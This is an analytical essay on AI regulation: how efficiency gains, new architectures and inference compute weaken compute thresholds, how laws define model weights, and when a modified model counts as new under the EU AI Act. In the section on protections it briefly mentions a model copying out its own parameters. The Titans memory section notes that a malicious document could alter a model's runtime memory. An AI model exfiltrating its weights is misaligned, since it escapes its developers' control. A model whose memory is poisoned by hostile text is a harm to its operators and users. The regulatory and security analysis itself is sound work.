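Researchers describe a change in a and b as a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

effective compute = efficiency × training compute

Efficiency is relative to an older method. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and the older method would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to get the same result, the efficiency is 3 and the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

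Equal training compute does not mean equal capability when models are released years apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came out five years after GPT-3 and took about the same amount of training compute, but according to Epoch AI, it does substantially better on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. Epoch AI uses this and other GPT models to derive an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

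Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that efficiency doubled every eight months in the decade or so to 2023. At that rate, it rises by a factor of 2^(24/8) = 8 in two years. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would then cover only models that would have taken at least 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train when the threshold was set. A developer could use 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that needed 10^25 FLOP two years earlier.

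The current rate of efficiency gains is very uncertain. The error bars on the estimates Epoch AI collected run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend, and most estimates assume that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Correcting for that assumption could make the rate in one of the best-known estimates as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's own best guess, which is meant to include reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

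| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | What a 10^25 FLOP model would have taken with the old methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 4 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2.83 times (Ho and colleagues, to 2023) | 8 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 100 | 10^27 |
| 50 times (high end of the interval) | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^28 |

All four rows imply that a fixed threshold weakens, but a legislature could not use them to set a schedule for revising it. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but prefer raw compute as the trigger because it is much easier to measure.

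### How much of the gain comes from architecture

Architecture may not have changed enough to explain such large efficiency gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Mixture-of-experts layers and a different form of attention seem unlikely to account for that much improvement on their own.

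Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They define the gain f(C) so that the new method, with compute C/f(C), matches the old method with compute C. If the old method has the constants a₁ and b₁, the new one has a₂ and b₂, and E is the same for both, then setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

When b₁ and b₂ are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is the same multiple at every scale. When the new method has the larger b, its loss falls faster with compute, and the gain keeps growing as developers train bigger models.

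The researchers trained small networks, with up to 29 million parameters, of three designs: a modern transformer, an early-style transformer without four later refinements, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent model before transformers replaced it. The two transformers had almost the same b, so the refinements, which included newer activation functions and position encodings, cut the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. Most of the individual changes tested saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than their separate effects would suggest.

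The LSTM, by contrast, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gap to 77 times at the training budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

For the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs:

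- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and amount of data
- 2.6 times from all the other changes they included

On a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply become gains that add, the one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the progress.

The 352 figure is much less certain than the 7.9 or the 29. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. A small error in either exponent would change the estimate greatly. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

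Even the more cautious estimates would matter to a regulator. If a new architecture were 77 times as efficient as the transformer, the gain estimated for 2017, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a transformer trained with almost 7.7 × 10^26. The new model would escape the European presumption, although the equivalent transformer would exceed every threshold now in law. Regulators might also get little warning, because an invention whose benefit grows with scale can seem to help only modestly, or even to hurt performance, in the small experiments academic researchers can afford.

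No public change since 2017 has been that large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the gains from better models and better data between 2019 and 2025. For each year they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. The factor of 3.7 also includes better optimisers and other changes to training, so architecture's share is smaller still.

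Patel and Han argue that model research still mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use manageable. A compute threshold accounts for this kind of progress, because a developer who can train a larger model also reports more compute. Data quality may also matter less in large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text. The newest recipe in their experiment, OLMo 2, is a dense transformer, so the results don't cover the architectures that have spread since.

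Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on mixture-of-experts models and instead took a factor of 2 from earlier literature. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure from a controlled comparison of a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model that each used 1.3 billion parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, and so about a third of the operations. It got there only about twice as fast in hours of training, because handling all its experts slowed the chips down.

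The gain from hybrids looks smaller. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Their hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A purely recurrent model kept up on many tasks but fell behind where it had to copy from the text or learn from examples in the prompt, a weakness that its fixed-size state helps to explain. The longest of these runs each took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual approximation, and a regulator who knew only that figure would have missed the recurrent model's weakness.

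These results also show how much effective compute depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new. The models' efficiency stays at twice that of a dense transformer, but relative to an LSTM it grows by about 63% a year, only because the models get bigger.

Even with a recent reference, the measured efficiency gain depends on the scale at which the methods are compared. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. In the example, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3. But if the company tries the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that they match only 2.5 × 10^25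 FLOP of the older compute, a gain of 2.5. Both figures are correct, so a law that set a threshold in effective compute would have to name the reference method and the scale of the comparison. Otherwise, two honest developers could report different totals for the same model.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released rare evidence from the largest models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training loss of the company's models and proposed it as a measure that developers could share for safety standards. The post gives the loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains with an example in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If a model is given "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate", the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned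 to it. Log-perplexity is the average of this loss over many tokens, and lower is better.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the later model gave it 47%. Small differences in loss can evidently go with very large differences in ability. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though it had no formula that told it in advance which abilities would arrive at which loss.

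In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by less each year, because the part above E shrinks by a constant percentage. The acceleration therefore needs another cause, such as a sudden jump in compute, much better methods or data, or a measurement flaw.

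Nobody outside OpenAI knows which. Raschka notes that the chart plots loss against dates and would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that, an outsider can't separate greater efficiency from greater spending, let alone tell how much of the efficiency came from architecture. There are at least two fairly ordinary explanations:

- On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then applied two years of research at once in a model of about March 2026 and followed that with several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation that any other has to beat.
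- The curve could be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects as much, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The blog itself thinks an artefact unlikely. It also raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models cut text into tokens.

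The catch-up explanation seems the simplest, since it requires no new discovery and fits the long flat stretch before 2026. If it is correct, the recent rate is temporary.

The flat stretch matters at least as much for compute thresholds. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, almost entirely through later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

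The mismatch appeared in the other direction in 2026, when loss began to fall faster but two composite indices of capability stayed on their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that the gap might exist because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

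The scaling laws that justify compute thresholds describe pre-training. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author on the 2020 study of scaling laws, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning doesn't show up in pre-training loss. European and Californian rules nevertheless count the operations of both stages toward one total, although nothing suggests that an operation contributes the same capability in each.

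Heim and Koessler saw this problem in 2024 and advised regulators to count only pre-training. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14%. Their advice no longer works well because leaving out reinforcement learning, though it would make the total more uniform, would drop the stage that produced much of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

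### Capability from inference compute

Operators can also improve a model's results without changing its weights by letting it compute for longer. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text it processes next, so the model can use more computation on harder problems. OpenAI says this reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, so measurements of loss don't capture the benefit.

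Another method is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If its attempts were independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a program that must pass a test and hard for business advice.

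Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute. That figure covers the whole change, including the reinforcement learning that taught the models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that the causes are hard to separate because companies increased inference compute, reinforcement learning and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months. Capabilities improved faster around then on other measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may mean that the gains are largest where a model can use a lot of computation and check its work.

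Looped models make inference compute part of the architecture. Geiping and colleagues tested their looped model with different numbers of passes through its core. The ARC tests in the table are multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Passes through the core | Operations per token | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 billion | 49% | 28% |
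| 8 | 28 billion | 65% | 35% |
| 16 | 52 billion | 69% | 38% |
| 32 | 100 billion | 70% | 38% |

All four rows describe the same weights and therefore the same training compute. With four passes the model is barely better than guessing on the harder test, and with sixteen it is clearly better. The last doubling adds almost nothing, although it nearly doubles the computation. In this model, then, operators can adjust depth mainly to save computation by accepting worse answers. A looped model that kept improving well beyond its training depth would be a greater problem for a training-compute threshold, because its developer could train it with little compute and leave customers to add the missing capability by running more passes.

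The thresholds don't count computation used at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the European AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the emerging British rules, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea also measure only training. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would bring a model from the Californian threshold to well below the European one.

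In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished inference used during training, for example to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, from inference used in deployment. Ord argued that rapid growth in deployment inference would derail governance by training-compute thresholds, while the effects of growth in training inference were harder to predict. The European total includes much of the inference done in training but leaves out inference in deployment.

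Adding deployment compute to the total would not fix this. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses 100 billion parameters for each token. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, and a thousand attempts at one problem take 2 × 10^18. Those attempts might turn a failure into a success, yet they use only one five-millionth as much compute as training did. All customers' use combined could take about as much compute as training, but that total would reflect the model's popularity more than what it can do for one determined user.

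Ansari also summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The European Commission's counting rules address much of the problem in the first three cases, because a provider must count the compute used to train any weights it starts from. Heavy use of inference remains a way to stay under the threshold, because it involves no additional training.

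### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, drew the harsher conclusion in 2024 that compute thresholds are a shortsighted way to regulate. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Thresholds also ignore what people do with a model after training. Hooker expects them to become obsolete quickly.

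Heim and Koessler accept much of the evidence but reply that Hooker judges thresholds by the wrong standard. They want a threshold to act as an initial filter that picks out a small number of models for closer attention. A crude measure is acceptable if it triggers light duties such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Only the results of those tests should decide which burdensome precautions the developer must take, and the developer should be able to drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. On this view, a threshold should be compared with other possible filters. Capability tests track risk better, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

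According to Ansari, Pistillo and co-authors similarly regard thresholds as a practical tool that regulators should combine with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Ansari would also keep thresholds for a first screening of models. None of these writers defends compute alone as a measure of risk, so their remaining disagreement with Hooker is about how quickly thresholds will stop being useful for screening.

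Heim and Koessler expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which is probably too optimistic. The results on LSTMs and transformers suggest long periods of small improvements with a rare large jump, and a fixed threshold handles large jumps worst. But where researchers have directly compared the architectures that have spread since 2017, they have found only two- or threefold gains, which occasional revisions of the threshold could easily absorb.

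The largest developers also use far more training compute than the thresholds specify. If xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI has estimated, a new architecture would have to be more than 50 times as efficient for an equally capable model to fall below the European threshold, and more than five times as efficient for it to fall below California's. Mixture-of-experts layers alone would not bring it below either threshold, but a gain like the one estimated for the transformer in 2017 would be enough for both. Even then, a leading company would probably use the saving to train a stronger model with the same compute, and so remain above both thresholds.

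Compute thresholds are more likely to miss companies just behind the leaders. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, and Epoch AI notes that the company seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. In Europe, the Commission can still designate such a model. In California, New York and South Korea, a company that matches last year's leaders with a tenth of the compute may never come under the rules.

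## What counts as model weights

Training compute determines which developers a law covers, and several of the duties that follow concern the model's weights, which are expensive to train but easy to copy. Anyone who steals the weight files gets the result of a long training run. In a dense transformer, those files contain everything the model has learned. Other designs store some of that information in separate files, running state, memory that changes during use, or a database, and the legal definitions don't treat all of these alike.

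### Four definitions and their purposes

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". The definition didn't require the parameter to be learned in training, so read literally, it includes settings that an engineer types in, such as the number of passes in a looped model. This breadth did little harm, because the order used the term mainly to gather information about how companies protected their weights and what happened when they published them. The NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications and information policy, repeated the definition in its report on published weights. It included the weights of fine-tuned models and of intermediate checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training. Including checkpoints is sensible, since one from late in training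 is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the tighter definition that export control needed. It added an entry, 4E091, to the US list of controlled goods and technologies. The entry covered the parameters of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and defined a parameter as "any value learned during training". A company would have needed a licence to send these values to any other country. The Bureau chose to control weights because basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. It exempted published weights and the weights of any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model.

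The entry never had practical effect. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found the framework still in the regulations a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that the rescission took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed entry 4E091.

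Of the three American definitions, only California's is in force. It defines a weight as a numerical parameter "adjusted through training" that affects the model's outputs. The definition is used in rules meant to protect models from theft and tampering. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, and unauthorised access, modification or theft must be reported if it leads to death or injury.

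In Europe, the term helps decide who qualifies for an exemption. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties if they publish the "parameters, including the weights" together with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The European Commission adds that what the provider publishes must be enough for people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The phrase "parameters, including the weights" treats weights as one kind of parameter, whereas the American export entry treated the two words as synonyms.

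The definitions differ on whether numbers that don't come from an ordinary training run count as model weights. The table applies each definition literally to a model above the relevant compute threshold.

| Numbers or data | Executive order (revoked) | Export entry (rescinded) | California | EU: must an open-source provider publish them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts stored separately | Weights | Covered | Weights | Yes |
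| Adapter added to a base model | Weights | Covered, with an exemption for most adapters to published models | Weights | Yes, if it is part of the released model |
| Running state or cached text | Arguably weights | Not covered | Not weights | No |
| Memory changed during use | Weights | Probably not covered | Unclear | Starting values only |
| Lookup table filled by training | Weights | Covered | Weights | Yes |
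| Lookup table filled by copying or counting | Weights | Not covered | Probably not weights | Probably |
| External database of documents | Not weights | Not covered | Not weights | Only if users need it to run the model |

### Experts and adapters

Operators of large mixture-of-experts models usually spread the experts over many chips, because no single chip has room for them all. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Someone who breaks into one machine might get only a few experts. The American definitions apply to individual numbers, so even a single expert's parameters count as weights, but California's statute doesn't specify how many weights a thief must take before "the model weights" have been stolen.

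A few experts are of little use by themselves. Despite the name, an expert can't answer questions alone, because every token passes through a different combination of experts in each layer. Suppose a model has 30 layers with 64 experts each, the router picks two per layer, and a thief has half the experts in every layer. If the router uses all experts equally and its choices are independent, the chance that the thief has both chosen experts in a given layer is (32/64) × (31/63), or about 25%. Over all 30 layers it is about 10^−18, so practically every token would need a missing expert. The thief could restrict the router to the stolen experts and train the damaged model further, which would probably cost much less than training a model from scratch. Partial theft is therefore a serious loss, even though the stolen part wouldn't work well at first.

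Adapters are small sets of parameters that change how a base model behaves. A common kind leaves a matrix W of the base model untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters. W has about 67 million, 256 times as many. A developer can store and send the adapter separately.

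A stolen adapter is useless without its base model, but if that model is public, the thief gets everything the developer added. Yet the export entry was stricter about adapters to secret models. It covered an adapter to a secret model, but exempted an adapter to a published one unless its training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations and more than 25% of the total. This was reasonable for export control, because a foreign developer could make an adapter to a public model with little compute and no help. The same exemption would be a bad way for a company to decide whether to secure an adapter it had trained on confidential data about dangerous pathogens.

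Adapters also make "modification" of the weights harder to define in California's law. An intruder who attaches an adapter can change the model's behaviour without altering any of its original weights. If the intruder permanently adds B·A into W instead, the outputs are the same as with the adapter attached, but millions of weights have changed. A court would probably treat both as tampering, although the statute's wording fits the second more easily.

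### Running state and cached text

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a recurrent model's state and a transformer's cache of keys and values as two forms of memory. In both, the model writes to the memory for each new token and reads from it to produce its output.

Training doesn't set the keys and values in the cache, so the Californian definition excludes them, as the export entry did. The executive order's definition could include them if a temporary value counts as a "parameter", since they help determine the output. Most of the numbers the rule covers could then be cached values rather than weights. In a transformer with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, a plain cache takes 2 × 80 × 8,192, or about 1.3 million, numbers per token. A context of a million tokens would take 1.3 trillion numbers, about twenty times the model's 64 billion parameters. Most recent designs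 shrink the cache by sharing keys and values within a layer, but it can still be larger than the weights.

A stolen cache or state normally reveals the conversation but not the model. That may be a grave breach of privacy, but the thief can't run anything with it without the weights that produced it. A public base model is again the exception, because the thief can download those weights. A company could run a public recurrent model through a long confidential manual, save the state, and load it whenever someone has a question. Anyone who copied that state could load it into the same model and get answers based on the manual. The file would serve the same purpose as an adapter, yet under California's definition it would contain no weights.

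### Memory that changes during use

Some newer designs have a memory module whose parameters change while the model is running. Titans, a family of models from Google Research, combines attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a small neural network, M, that stores older text in its own parameters. For each token, or for a block of tokens at once, the model does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's vector x_t by two trained matrices to get a key k_t and a value v_t.
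2. The memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its error is ℓ = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖².
3. The model calculates the gradient ∇ℓ, which measures how each of the memory's parameters contributed to the error. Behrouz and colleagues call this the surprise.
4. The model changes the memory's parameters to reduce the error:

S_t = η_t · S_(t−1) − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_(t−1) + S_t

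The number θ_t controls how strongly the current surprise affects the memory. The term with η_t, called momentum, carries over some of the earlier surprise. Without momentum, the model might record a surprising sentence and then miss important details that follow. The number α_t controls how much the memory forgets. To read the memory, the model gives it a query and uses the output, without changing any parameters.

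Suppose, for example, that the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, θ is 0.25, and there is no momentum or forgetting. The first time the model reads this pair, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so the memory moves to 0.5. The second time, the gradient is −1 and the memory moves to 0.75. The repeated pair produces a smaller gradient, meaning less "surprise", and so changes the memory less.

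During ordinary training, the model learns how to memorise. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, explains that forgetting and momentum depend on the input and that the model learns to set them during this training, the "outer loop". After release, the memory's contents come from the text the user supplies.

It is unclear whether ordinary use "adjusts" these parameters "through training" in the sense of California's law. The update uses gradient descent, the same basic procedure that trains the rest of the network, and Behrouz and colleagues treat the memory's training as "an online learning problem". But the statute's list of what counts towards training compute mentions the original training run and later modifications that the developer applies, and a customer who pastes in a report is not obviously doing either.

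The exact wording may matter. California's definition covers a parameter that training adjusts, so if the developer trained the memory's starting values, each parameter arguably remains a weight whatever number it later holds. The export entry covered a *value* learned during training, and that description fits less well once use has replaced the starting value with a new one.

The mathematics doesn't supply a clear boundary either. If the memory is a single matrix that starts at zero, its first update adds 2θ_t · v_t · k_t^T. Linear attention adds the same thing to its running matrix, apart from the factor 2θ_t. An engineer could accurately call the result either a state or a parameter that has had one step of training. How California's definition applies would then depend on which description the developer chose, which makes this a definition failure.

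The little evidence available suggests that a stolen memory would contain little of a model's general ability. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans and trained it on 30% of a collection of news articles. They then froze the rest of the network so that only the memory learned from new articles. After 50 passes through the data, the model's scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they slowly got worse with further passes. The researchers suspect that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

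When all the parts had trained together, adding the memory still improved film recommendations in a test, raising a measure of how high the right film ranked from 0.342 to 0.437. These were small models that processed text in blocks of 32 to 128 tokens, so a large commercial model might behave differently. A memory could also reveal secrets even if it carried none of the model's skill. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can work with contexts of more than two million tokens, enough to hold a large amount of a company's source code.

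If the memory counts as weights, tampering with weights becomes much easier, because anyone who gets the model to read a malicious document has modified its weights without breaking into a computer.

### Lookup tables and databases

Every language model has a table with a vector for each token. A designer can also store vectors for pairs or longer sequences of tokens. This lets the model store more facts with little extra computation, because it reads only a few rows at a time. A table with 100 million rows of 1,000 numbers each has 100 billion parameters, and an operator can keep it in cheap memory away from the main chips. If the developer trained the table along with the network, all four definitions cover the table.

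The developer could instead fill the table by counting how often words occur together, or by copying in vectors that another program calculated. The finished table might be just as useful to the model and to a thief, but its numbers would not be "adjusted through training". The European phrase "parameters, including the weights" fits this case better because it allows for parameters that are not weights.

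An external database is further removed from the weights. Many products search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages into the model's input. The executive order distinguished an AI model, one component of an information system, from the whole AI system, and the database is part of the system but not the model. California defines a model more loosely, as an "engineered or machine-based system", so someone could argue that a closely connected database is part of the model. Even then, the documents would not be numerical parameters learned in training.

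This is the right result for most products, because the database holds ordinary business information and the model works without it. It works less well if a developer trains a small model to reason and stores nearly all the facts it relies on in the database. Securing only the weights would protect the model's reasoning ability, but a thief could still get a collection of laboratory protocols by taking the database alone. Similarly, publishing only the weights would leave users without most of the facts the model relies on.

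### Code and configuration

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason for controlling only weights was convincing for ordinary transformers, because their designs are so similar that an engineer who has the weights can often run them with standard software. But weights from a more unusual architecture may be useless until someone works out how to connect them.

The weights of the looped model that Geiping and colleagues trained don't specify which layers to repeat, how many times to run them, or that the first pass starts from a random state. Someone who guessed the loop but ran it too few times would get much worse answers than the model can give. A router's weights determine how it scores the experts, but the number of experts to use is normally a separate setting. A large lookup table is unusable without the rule that assigns each sequence of tokens to a row.

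The published description of a model can leave out details needed to reproduce it, as happened with Titans. Di Nepi and colleagues found that the original publication came without code and didn't specify the number of layers or attention heads, how the model encoded the position of each token, or whether its predictions should use all blocks of text or only the last. They had to try several alternatives, and their version fell short of the published forecasting results. They attribute the gap partly to their simplified implementation and limited tuning.

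They had no weights either, and weights would have made the task easier. The shapes of the matrices reveal much of the design, and an engineer can test guesses about the rest by checking how well the model predicts ordinary text. Keeping the code secret therefore delays a capable thief, perhaps by days or weeks, but the weights still need protection.

Missing code is a bigger problem for open-source releases, because their purpose is to let other people use the model. The European Commission's guidelines deal with this fairly well. They require providers to publish the technical means for building the model into other systems, such as instructions and tools, which "may include" the right configuration. A provider could hardly meet the general requirement of usability for a looped model, or one with a router, without publishing that configuration. The guidelines also deny the open-source exemption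 to a provider that charges for a service the model needs to work, so a company could not claim it while publishing its weights and renting out access to a necessary lookup table.

### What companies have to protect

California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They may redact details for security reasons, so the public version can be quite general. The requirement doesn't cover running state, altered memory, routing code or databases. Developers that protect these do so by choice or because of other laws, such as those on privacy and trade secrets.

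The European rules for models with systemic risk are broader. Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents, which in the Commission's view include serious security breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", even if nobody is injured. The Commission gives the theft of parameters as an example, including when a model copies out its own. The guidelines don't mention state or memory either, but because parameters are only an example, a regulator could apply the same wording to a stolen lookup table or store of saved memories if the breach was serious enough.

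Changing the definition of model weights to include memory would not be enough to protect it. Finished weights are a limited set of files that rarely change, so a company can restrict access to a few employees and keep track of every copy. A model like Titans produces different memory values for each session, on whichever machine serves the customer. If the company saves those values so the customer can continue the next day, it soon has millions of small files, most of them harmless but a few containing a customer's valuable secrets.

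## When a changed or converted model is still the same model

Most of the AI Act's duties for developers apply to each model separately. The provider must document the model, summarise its training data and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. Someone therefore has to decide whether an altered version is still the old model or a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune, compress and merge models, and they can also replace much of a model's architecture while keeping most of its weights.

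### One lifecycle for each large pre-training run

The European Commission identifies a model by its history. It treats all the provider's work from the start of the "large pre-training run" onwards, before or after release, as part of a single model's lifecycle. This foundational run builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. The test doesn't mention architecture, so a company that replaces half the attention layers in its own transformer with recurrent ones still legally has the same model.

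A provider that makes such a change must still keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. So in most cases, the classification determines whether the provider updates an existing file or starts a new one.

Whether a converted model counts as the same model can also affect deadlines. The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models throughout their lifecycle, so a company could convert a transformer from 2024 into a hybrid in 2026 and argue that it still has until August 2027 to comply. In *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance finds support for this argument in the Commission's guidelines but doesn't consider the matter settled. It interprets the guidelines to mean that another large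 pre-training run produces a new model.

In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, the AI Office proposed that a provider's changes to its own model would create a distinct model if they used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant rules. For models with systemic risk, that was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final guidelines keep a one-third rule only for changes by other companies. The AI Office also warned in the draft that the focus on the large pre-training run was "especially likely to change" as technology developed.

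Providers now have to apply these distinctions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Changes by another company

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission asks whether

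C_modification > C_original / 3

A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed value instead.

| What the modifier knows | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute, exactly or by estimate | A third of that compute |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Neither the compute nor any sign of systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

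The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifications usually involve training on additional data, and training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The fixed values, which apply when a modifier can't estimate the original model's compute, can be much stricter. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that can estimate this may use almost 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times as much as one that can't.

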